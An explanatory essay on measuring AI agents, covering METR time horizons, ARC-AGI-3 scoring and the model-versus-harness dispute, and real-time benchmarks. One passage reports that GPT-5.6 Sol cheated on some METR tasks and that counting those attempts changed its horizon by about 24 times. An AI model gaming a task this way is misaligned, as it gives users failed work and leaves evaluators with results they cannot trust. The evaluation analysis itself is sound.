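Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the system has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task, and an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

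The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system can keep working. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person eight hours may take an agent less time. A thousand one-hour problems in a row don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each solve one. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as repairing a complex program where each fix exposes another fault.

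The units can also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

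### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. The 50% horizon is then the system's half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t / h)

This is the earlier formula pⁿ, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% success, the task length would have to be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

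The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than Ord's model predicts. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, compared with the roughly 93 minutes Ord's model predicts at 80%. The table compares Ord's curve with a logistic curve through both measured points.

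| Human time | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

Opus 4.5 was thus less reliable at short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and the logistic curve predicts a higher success rate at long ones. These figures are quite uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a later estimate of the model's 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

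Zhao quotes Ord as concluding in 2026 that failure rates probably aren't constant after all, and that they fall as a task goes on. If so, an agent that survived the first hour of a long job would be less likely to fail in the next. But Zhao shows that the horizon curve can't establish this. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 16 hours. The combined 50% horizon is about 3 hours and the 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 rather than the 0.32 that a single constant failure rate would give. The failure rate within every task is still constant. It appears to fall because the successes at longer times are mostly on easy tasks.

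If agents had a constant failure rate on each task, the horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four would be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter in METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs of the same task, all runs succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

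Under Zhao's assumptions, the older data for five leading models are evidence against a falling failure rate, while the results from the newer data depend on how METR obtained the human times. High agreement may also mean only that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Separating these explanations would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Horizons in 2026

In May 2026, METR reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

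Scoring also became a problem. In June, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three 50% horizons, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon. A user who wanted the work done would call a cheated attempt a failure, but someone concerned about the model's capabilities might object that it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. The choice changes the result by a factor of about 24, and two of the three figures are far above the 16-hour limit.

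In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

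Results from ordinary work are also lower than the horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too optimistic, because benchmarks favour tasks that software can mark. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates. OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement, but the success rates are still low enough to be compatible with Naam's argument.

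### Human baselines, cost and contamination

People can take a fixed-question test in much the same form as a machine, so to compare them, testers mainly need to find a suitable group of people and decide which tools to allow. For long jobs, testers also have to choose what to compare, such as completion or speed. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. Those scores count completed tasks. An earlier study cited in that paper found that agents took longer than people on OSWorld, while METR finds agents faster than people at software tasks, partly because they can often write a program in a single pass.

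How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience but know nothing about the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. On the other hand, METR usually averages only the successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler calculates that including failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

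The number of tokens used to answer one fixed question is often small enough to ignore, though long reasoning and repeated attempts can change that. On long tasks, ignoring token use can reverse the conclusion about which system is better to use in practice. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% on OSWorld 2.0, well below Opus 4.8, but used less than a fifth as many tokens. A user could therefore run GPT-5.5 five times with fewer tokens than one run of Opus 4.8, although the extra runs help only if the user can tell which attempt worked.

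An agent that uses fewer tokens isn't necessarily cheaper to run. Qwen-CUA's larger model wrote about 135,000 tokens per task and its smaller one about 245,000, but a token from a larger model usually costs more to produce. *cua-speedrun* therefore compares agents by score, time and money together.

Contamination means that test material has reached the model before the test. A model that has seen a fixed question and its answer can repeat the answer. Environments offer some protection, since an agent still has to find the right button on the page in front of it. But SWE-bench draws on public projects whose repairs are also public, so a model may have memorized the repair. An agent with a browser may also find a published solution during the test.

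METR keeps some tasks private and uses model providers that agree not to retain its data. XLANG Lab runs its own copies of 31 websites so that the test stays stable when the real sites change. It also released its tasks and records of agents attempting them, which lets other researchers check the work, but later models could train on them.

### What follows from a high score

A high score on fixed questions justifies the claim that a system can answer questions of that kind when someone else has gathered the information and stated the problem. That may be all a mathematician who wants a proof needs. But the score gives little reason to expect the system to find missing information itself, such as a lost receipt.

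A high score in an environment shows that a particular combination of model, harness, tools and budget can finish the work there. How well it does other jobs has to be tested separately, and the results have sometimes been disappointing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, although both involve ordinary desktop work. XLANG Lab found that the agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check, but rarely failed at clicking or coding. The short tasks in OSWorld-Verified had given them few chances to make these mistakes.

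A 50% horizon of 16 hours is good evidence that a system can sometimes do difficult work, which matters a great deal if someone can check the result. But it doesn't show that the system is reliable enough to do a two-hour job unsupervised. That would require a high pass^k on similar jobs.

Neither kind of score directly measures generality, even when it is near 100%. Under ARC Prize's definition, testers would also need to know how much experience the system required, so ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in unfamiliar games. Under definitions based on breadth, how much scores vary across kinds of work matters more than their average. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, most of which scripts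 cannot grade.

METR's November update included a task in which models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

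## Whether the model or its harness deserves the credit

When a system scores well in a working environment, either the model or its harness could deserve the credit. ARC-AGI-3 is a good place to separate the two, because several groups have run the same models on it with different harnesses. Claude Opus 5 has scored both 30% and 100%, and GPT-6 Astra has scored both 63% and 99.9%.

### A game without instructions

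ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

The games test four abilities, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes one game, ls20, as a maze in which stepping on a switch changes an icon elsewhere on the screen. A new player has to press keys to find out what moves (exploration), notice the link between the switch and the icon (modelling), guess what counts as winning (goal-setting), and then find a route (planning and execution).

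ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two testers completed each one, usually out of ten or slightly more. Individual testers often failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and testers finished the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten testers finished the game r11l, but only two out of 14 finished bp35.

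### Scoring by number of moves

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule in force in November 2026. For each level that a system completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trying moves at random. Reasoning and internal tool calls don't count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

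The human figure is the upper median of the first-time players who completed the level, which means third place out of four or five. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, which meant one lucky run could set the standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very strong results on most levels can make up for a poor one.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a system completes five of a game's six levels, matching the human figure on the first two and taking twice as many actions on the next three. Its score for the game is

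(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 6/21, or about 29%

We can't tell from a score of 30% how many games a system can finish, because another system could get a similar total by playing three games in ten perfectly and failing the rest. A score of 30% is also not obviously far below an ordinary person's, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

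### From below 1% to 30%

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the revised results. These scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but does show to companies' models during tests. The models received a short prompt telling them they were playing a game and should try to win, and each reply carried over to the next turn.

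*ARC-AGI-3* also reports that a team at Duke University built a harness that let the model search and process its record of past moves with Python code. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with this harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that specially built harnesses don't transfer from games their builders have seen to games they haven't. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the 97.1% as a score on a known environment.

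This pair of results doesn't quite support that conclusion. The harness builders had worked on three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and did not have access to the rest of the public set, so TR87 was apparently new to them too. BP35 was also harder for people. Two of 14 testers finished it, compared with six of 12 for TR87. The harness seems to have transferred to one new game and failed on another, harder one.

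Models then improved quickly without such help. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Opus 5.

Since Opus 5 had no special harness, the credit seems to belong to the model. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better logical reasoning, and observed the model translating games into algebra. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles.

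Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides some indirect evidence for this. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, people can prepare a system for a test through its training as well as its harness, and a rule against special harnesses does not cover training.

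### What the two harnesses preserve

OpenAI objected that ARC Prize's harness had held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings, without changing the network. It kept the model's private reasoning between actions, and it used compaction instead of dropping old messages. With these settings, the model also used about a sixth as many output tokens.

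When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

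Suppose a model works out in its private reasoning that it must press a switch twice to open a door. With the Standard harness, the model retains this discovery only if it writes it in its notes. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning itself is still available at the next move, at least until compaction. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize does not add tools such as code execution by default, so the two harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember.

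Astra's scores depended heavily on the harness at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores in the two columns, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, although people usually compare them. The columns differ by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 60 at medium. ARC Prize scores a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column probably mean little.

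More thinking helped a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. One plausible explanation is that a model that has lost its earlier reasoning must work out much of the game again at each move, which it does better when it thinks for longer. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from a fuller record of the game.

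The better memory also saved money. At maximum effort, the Standard run cost $26,098 and the Provider Adapter run cost $17,332.

The model deserves part of the credit. TNW points out that the fair comparison between models is with the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That 55-point gain came from the model and its training. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand, which must be especially useful when only notes carry over from one move to the next.

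### Other harnesses, strong and weak models

In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported a score of 100 on ARC-AGI-3 for AVO, a coding agent that uses Opus 5. AVO has persistent memory, tools for writing and running programs, and a supervisor that can step in when the main agent stops making progress. NVIDIA first used it to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. It explored more than 500 directions and beat an established program by up to 10.5%. NVIDIA says it kept the same agent for ARC-AGI-3 and changed only the task-specific tools and the evaluation.

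NVIDIA's announcement sets this result beside Opus 5's 30%, but the two scores come from different games. ARC Prize measured the 30% on the 55 semi-private games, while NVIDIA itself ran AVO on the 25 public ones. It isn't clear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3% against 7.8%), which fits the paper's description, though this is only one model.

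A comparison within the public set is more useful. The Decoder reported in July that models tested without extra harnesses had solved six of the 25 public games. AVO completed all 25, which have 183 levels in total. If NVIDIA's report is accurate, AVO added a great deal, although the exact amount is unknown. Strands Agents' developers report a similar result of 99.95% for Opus 5 with their open-source toolkit.

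Scores on public games need extra caution because developers can study the games in advance. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The foundation keeps public scores off its official leaderboard partly because such programs are possible. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA used anything like it.

A result from November 2026 shows that a good harness can also score close to zero. Banwait lists a self-reported score of 95.5% on the public games for Prime Agent, an open harness, with Opus 5. Banwait then adapted Prime Agent for the ARC Prize competition, which requires an openly available model and allows only one graphics card, nine hours and no internet access. On the hidden games it scored between 0.00% and 0.27%. In ten of the games, it restarted levels more than 350 times without completing one. The games and the time limit changed along with the model,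 so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution, but the harness alone evidently doesn't explain the 95.5%.

Banwait's next system, Sarbloh, reached 16.53% on the hidden games, compared with 1.21% for the winner of the competition's first milestone prize. Ordinary human-written code does much of the perception in Sarbloh, analysing each grid before the model receives it. The code lists the objects, calculates which areas the player can reach, and guesses what each object does. It pairs each guess with a quick move that would test it.

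Banwait concludes that models fail at these games because they misperceive the grid, and that planning is seldom the main problem. In one trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the first level of ls20 after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as raw numbers, but completed it in 12 to 24 when it received a picture. ARC Prize had argued that perception could not be the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on TR87 using the Duke harness and the existing format. Banwait's evidence is weak because it comes from a single trial. ARC Prize's argument is also weak, because the Duke harness let the model process grids with Python, which may have helped the model perceive them.

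### The dispute over memory

ARC Prize objects to harnesses made for its benchmark because the resulting scores may measure the intelligence of the people who built the harnesses. If a programmer plays the games, notices that switches and doors are common, and tells the model to look for them, the programmer has done part of the exploration. François Chollet argues that ordinary people can solve a new game without instructions or tools, so a generally intelligent system should not need a person to prepare it for each task.

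OpenAI replies that its two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, contain nothing about the games. It trains its models to work with both and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. One can extend the argument to the human baseline. ARC Prize says that people and AI systems received identical information, but nobody made the human testers forget their thoughts after every key press. A person who had to play that way might also do badly, and we would not usually conclude that the person couldn't reason.

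On the other hand, a model in the Standard harness still has some memory, because it can keep notes. A person with a poor memory can play a game this way if they write down the right things. Deciding what will matter later is part of intelligence, and the Standard harness tests it more severely than the Provider Adapter does. Astra's 62.7% is therefore a meaningful score, although it doesn't measure how well Astra plays with the memory its users normally get.

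The two sides have since moved closer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that were not developed for the benchmark and are available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He still rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now states in its policy that its two harnesses measure different things, and it reports their results separately.

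*ARC-AGI-3* anticipated that the boundary between model and harness would move, and gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. If retained memory is also built into models, a future test of "the model alone" may include much of what people now call the harness.

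### A test for harnesses

Chollet's distinction suggests checking, for any result, whether the builders made the harness before they knew the task and whether it works unchanged on other tasks. If both are true, the builders' knowledge of the task can't explain the score, and the system deserves the credit, even if people still disagree about how much of that credit belongs to the network.

The Duke harness fails on timing because its builders developed it on three of the games. Its success on TR87 suggests that it was more than a set of answers to those three, but TR87 is a game of the same kind. Sarbloh also fails, because Banwait designed it for coloured grids with objects and switches, and it would be no use for a task such as booking a train. Its score on hidden games is still good evidence that it doesn't depend on knowing each game.

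The Standard harness also fails the timing test if that test is taken literally, because ARC Prize wrote the harness for this benchmark and knows every game. But the harness contains only an instruction to win and a way to keep notes, and it would need little change for another turn-based task. This suggests that timing matters only as a safeguard against builders putting what they know about a task into the harness, so it matters less when anyone can read the harness and see that it contains no such knowledge.

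The Provider Adapter meets both conditions, but I have one reservation about how its settings were chosen. OpenAI already used its memory features for other work, but it proposed them for ARC-AGI-3 after seeing disappointing scores. Choosing general settings by looking at results can overstate how well they work. This is less of a concern here because ARC Prize later ran the test itself on games it doesn't publish. Astra's 99.9% is therefore best read as the score of a model with general-purpose memory.

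AVO partly passes, since its core came from work on graphics chips, which is very different from these puzzles. But NVIDIA changed the task-specific tools for ARC-AGI-3, and those are the parts most likely to contain knowledge of the games. ARC Prize could help settle this by running AVO on the semi-private games. The Strands Agents result needs the same check.

The questions do not cover training. Opus 5 scored 30.16% and Astra scored 62.7% with harnesses that had no special knowledge of the games, but either company could have trained its model on similar puzzles after March. Alberto reports that ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which would allow a better experiment. Companies could submit a fixed model and harness before anyone outside the foundation knows the format, and ARC Prize could run the model with that harness and with its own.

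## What happens when the world does not wait

The games in ARC-AGI-3, like most tests of agents that work through a screen, don't change until the agent acts, so a model can think about one key press for ten minutes without missing anything. Outside such tests, fares change, cars move and people interrupt. Someone reaching for a cup keeps watching it and corrects her hand on the way, but a model that thinks for ten seconds before each click acts on what the screen showed ten seconds earlier. Critics think this delay rules tool-using systems out of much of what people do, however well the systems score when the environment waits.

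How much harm a delay does depends on how quickly the relevant part of the world changes. Suppose that changes come at random, once every m seconds on average. The chance that an observation is still correct after a delay of d seconds is then

e^(−d / m)

If a train fare changes once an hour on average, a price that is ten seconds old is still right 99.7% of the time. If gaps in traffic last two seconds on average, a gap seen ten seconds ago is still there less than 1% of the time, but a person who reacts within a quarter of a second would find it there 88% of the time.

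Prediction can make up for some of the delay. A tennis player swings at where the ball will be, and a slow system can do the same if the motion is regular enough. But unpredictable changes in direction still put a slow system at a disadvantage.

### Decisions per second

Eric Jang's *Ultra Instinct* (2025) compares people and AI systems by how many decisions they make per second. Chat models at the time took about half a second to start a reply, and Jang credits them with one or two decisions a second. People make about five to ten a second in conversation, and they decide where to look and put their hands and feet about ten times a second. An assistant that reacted within a tenth of a second could notice someone walking towards a door and open it for them. Jang predicts that by late 2027, systems will seem "incomplete" if they can't act well at every speed from one decision in ten seconds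 to ten decisions a second.

These are rough estimates, and Jang has an interest in the conclusion. He works for 1X, which makes humanoid robots, and the post ends by inviting readers to join his team. His figure for chat models also makes agents that reason before they act look faster than they are, because it reflects how soon a model starts its reply rather than how long it takes to reach a decision. In tests from 2026, several leading models took three to seven seconds per decision.

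### The same games at different speeds

A model may score low in a live game because it is too slow, or because the game is too hard for it at any speed. *Gym-Anything-RT* separates these explanations by changing only the clock. It consists of 100 small games that coding agents built and other agents checked. In one, the player must enter a code by clicking the keys of an on-screen keyboard. The keyboard turns in three dimensions and changes direction at irregular moments, so a key has often moved by the time the click arrives.

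The researchers ran each game at normal speed, in slow motion, or frozen until the agent acted. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra at the hardest level and extra-high reasoning effort. The middle column shows how far the game advances while a model thinks for ten seconds.

| Speed of the game | Game time during ten seconds of thought | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 seconds | 9% |
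| 4 times slower | 2.5 seconds | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 seconds | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 seconds | 57% |
| Paused | none | 75% |

Slowing the game by a factor of 64 has roughly the same effect as making the model 64 times faster. The table therefore suggests what Astra could do in these games on much faster computers, without any other improvement.

One of the researchers also tried 20 of the games at normal speed, without having seen them before, and solved nine (45%). This was only one person, whose true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. But nothing here suggests that Astra would do much worse than a person if it could react about as quickly.

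More reasoning barely helped in the live games. Astra solved 8% of them with low reasoning effort and 9% with extra high effort. When the game ran 64 times slower, the extra reasoning raised its score from 42% to 57%, and when the game paused, it raised the score from 58% to 75%. Longer thought seems to lead to better decisions, but at normal speed they come too late to help much.

The gap between 57% and 75% is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that some games stay difficult as long as anything moves. But a paused game also gives the agent three to six frames of recent motion, while a live game returns only the current frame, so some of the gain from pausing may come from seeing which way things are moving.

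The researchers also built a second version of each game that poses the same task without requiring quick reactions. In the keyboard game, for example, the keys stay put while the agent decides. Astra solved 66% of these versions, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57%, compared with 5% of the originals. Speed explains most of these two models' failures on the original games.

Weaker models struggle even without time pressure. The smaller GPT-6 Luna solved 1% of the live games and 17% of the untimed versions, while two open Qwen models solved at most 2% of either. Luna also had trouble working out unfamiliar controls. In games where it had to discover how the interface worked, a written rulebook raised its average score across all difficulty levels from 11.3% to 16.2%.

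The researchers wanted games in which speed is essential, so Astra's 9% does not mean that 91% of ordinary activities are too fast for it. They removed ways to avoid acting quickly, such as a brake that stopped the moving parts. They had 64 of the 100 games redesigned because the earlier versions either didn't require real-time action or let an agent avoid it.

### A clock that counts tokens

A live score also depends on the company that runs the model, since a busy server can make a good model miss its chance. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REALTIME-BENCH*, therefore used three clocks. Their benchmark has 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction without bidding more than $3,600, and 20 games, such as steering a snake to five apples. The wall clock runs in real time, and the paused clock stops while the model thinks. The token clock moves forward by a fixed amount for each token the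 model writes, including its reasoning:

delay = n / (Bf)

Here n is the number of tokens that the model writes before it acts, f is the number of observations per second, and B is the number of tokens that fill the time between two observations. Tang and colleagues set f to 1 and B to 64, so every 64 tokens count as one second. A model that writes 640 tokens acts ten seconds late, even if its computers produced them in two seconds. If a cinema seat sells eight seconds after it appears, this model misses it, but a model that writes only 128 tokens acts after two seconds and can still book it.

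Claude Opus 5 shows how the clock can change the value of reasoning. The wall-clock figures here come from the first of three runs.

| Clock | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 62% | 70% |
| Token | 44% | 30% |
| Wall | 18% | 14% |

All six models that Tang and colleagues tested on the three clocks did better with more reasoning when the clock paused. Under time pressure the results were mixed, though Kimi K3 still improved from 24% to 36% on the token clock. That gain is only six of the 50 tasks, so the result for any one model could be partly luck.

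Opus 5 probably does better on the token clock than on the wall clock because the token clock doesn't count network delays or the time needed to process a screenshot. But it still does much worse on the token clock than on the paused clock, so faster servers alone would not be enough. Opus 5 also writes more than the available time allows.

GPT-6 Astra did best when tasks ran in real time. It completed 44% of the tasks in its best run, and the share it completed in all three runs (pass^3) was 36%. It took about four seconds per decision.

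Speed alone was not enough either. Jev, a TypeSafe model that picks from a list of options without writing text, took less than half a second per decision but completed only 12% of the tasks. That figure appears to count the 20 games as failures, though Jev did not play them because it can't process images. On the web tasks alone, its success rate would be about 20%, still far below Astra's 52.2%.

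Tang and colleagues had a language model read the records of failed attempts and choose the main cause of each. It attributed 19% of the failures to thinking too long, 13% to acting when the agent should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9% to losing track of a change. Another 21% ran out of time or steps, or stopped early, without a clearer cause. Slow servers may have caused some of these failures, so timing could matter in more than the 41% of cases in the first three groups.

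Some of these mistakes have little to do with slow computers. In Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, then checked the coordinates repeatedly and took 12.5 seconds. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop sales for cancelled cruises. It closed two departures, but an update reopened one of them. The model received a screenshot showing the change, waited ten seconds and moved on, so customers could still book the cancelled cruise.

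### Web tasks and games

Tang and colleagues also paid 27 people to attempt the tasks, with five people trying each one. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7.3% of the time and Astra 52.2%. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. Across all 50 tasks, people succeeded about 33% of the time, while Astra averaged about 43%. So an agent that needs four seconds per decision can beat people at some tasks with a running clock.

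People did surprisingly poorly on the web tasks, especially since Tang and colleagues had adjusted the tasks to be feasible for them. The researchers suggest that agents know more about such websites and understand detailed instructions faster. But participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting the clock, so reading speed can't fully explain the result.

The comparison also favoured the agents in two ways. An agent received a list of the things it could click on, and the clock stopped while the harness carried out its clicks and typing. People had to find the right button and type while the clock ran. Someone who does this work every day might also do much better than a participant new to the task.

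The games favoured people, who acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. Agents also received only one image per second, so even a model that decided instantly could miss an enemy changing direction between two images. The agents' low scores in games therefore reflect how rarely they received images as well as how slowly they responded.

### When a faster model beats a better one

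Researchers had described this conflict between speed and quality before the current models appeared. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, expressed it by changing what an agent's reward depends on:

r = Σ R(aₜ₊Δ | Eₜ₊Δ), summed over the decisions

Here t is the time of the observation, Δ is how long the model takes to decide, a is its action and E is the state of the environment. If the environment waits, the action can be judged against what the model saw at time t. Otherwise, it has to be judged against the state at time t + Δ, when it takes effect. A jump that was right when the model saw the enemy is no use if the enemy hits the player before the model has decided.

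Kang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Storing some of a model's numbers less precisely made it faster but worsened its decisions. In the fighting game Street Fighter, a model with 3 billion parameters that answered in 195 milliseconds did best. The smallest model answered in 142 milliseconds but did worse. The game accepts only about one action every 200 milliseconds, so the extra speed didn't help.

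In simulated stock trading, the largest model earned the most when it answered in 713 milliseconds. Versions with half as many parameters were faster but lost money because they made bad decisions. Kang and colleagues chose the rule for how prices worsened with delay, so the best speed may be different in a real market. Still, neither the fastest nor the slowest setup did best in either test.

The same conflict appears with much better models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. Its benchmark is called RealtimeBench but is separate from the one by Tang and colleagues. The agents received a text description of the game, so they did not have to interpret images. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six. But it needed about 19 seconds per response, and when the games kept running, its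 average score was 1.51, compared with 13.51 for Jev. A score of 100 means reaching a target the researchers set for each game.

Much shorter delays can also make a model fail. In one round of Snake, a model chose to turn left, which was safe when it received the description of the game. Its response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake went down one more square before turning and ran into a trap. Being fast was not enough either, since none of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested scored above 16.62 on average without further help.

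*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it answers without reasoning. On single questions, such as whether a message is an attempt at fraud, Jev was right 72.6% of the time and took about a third of a second, while Claude Opus 5.5 was right 81.1% of the time and took 2.3 seconds. That 8.5-point loss in accuracy would be acceptable for many uses, especially since Jev cost about 200 times less per request.

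The accuracy lost by answering faster can matter more when each decision affects the next. GPT-6 Luna took 1.3 seconds per request when it wrote out its answers, as it normally does, and 0.14 seconds through another interface that returns only a probability for each option. The faster interface lowered its accuracy on single questions from 71.2% to 68.6%, a relative drop of about 4%, and its success rate in tasks with many steps from 22.9% to 16.9%, a relative drop of about a quarter.

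Some of the environments Chen and colleagues used, including driving and the shooting game Doom, keep changing while a model decides, but others, such as web shopping, do not. The overall success rate combines both kinds, so it shows the drawbacks of quick decisions better than their benefits.

Much of the delay in leading agents comes from the text they write before they choose an option, and from the online services that run them. Gemma-4-31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, needed only 0.06 seconds per request when it ran on local hardware and answered without reasoning, so a fairly large network can choose faster than a person can react. Gemma also had the highest success rate in the tasks with many steps (32.9%), although the comparison left out Opus 5.5 and Astra.

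### Speed as a part of generality

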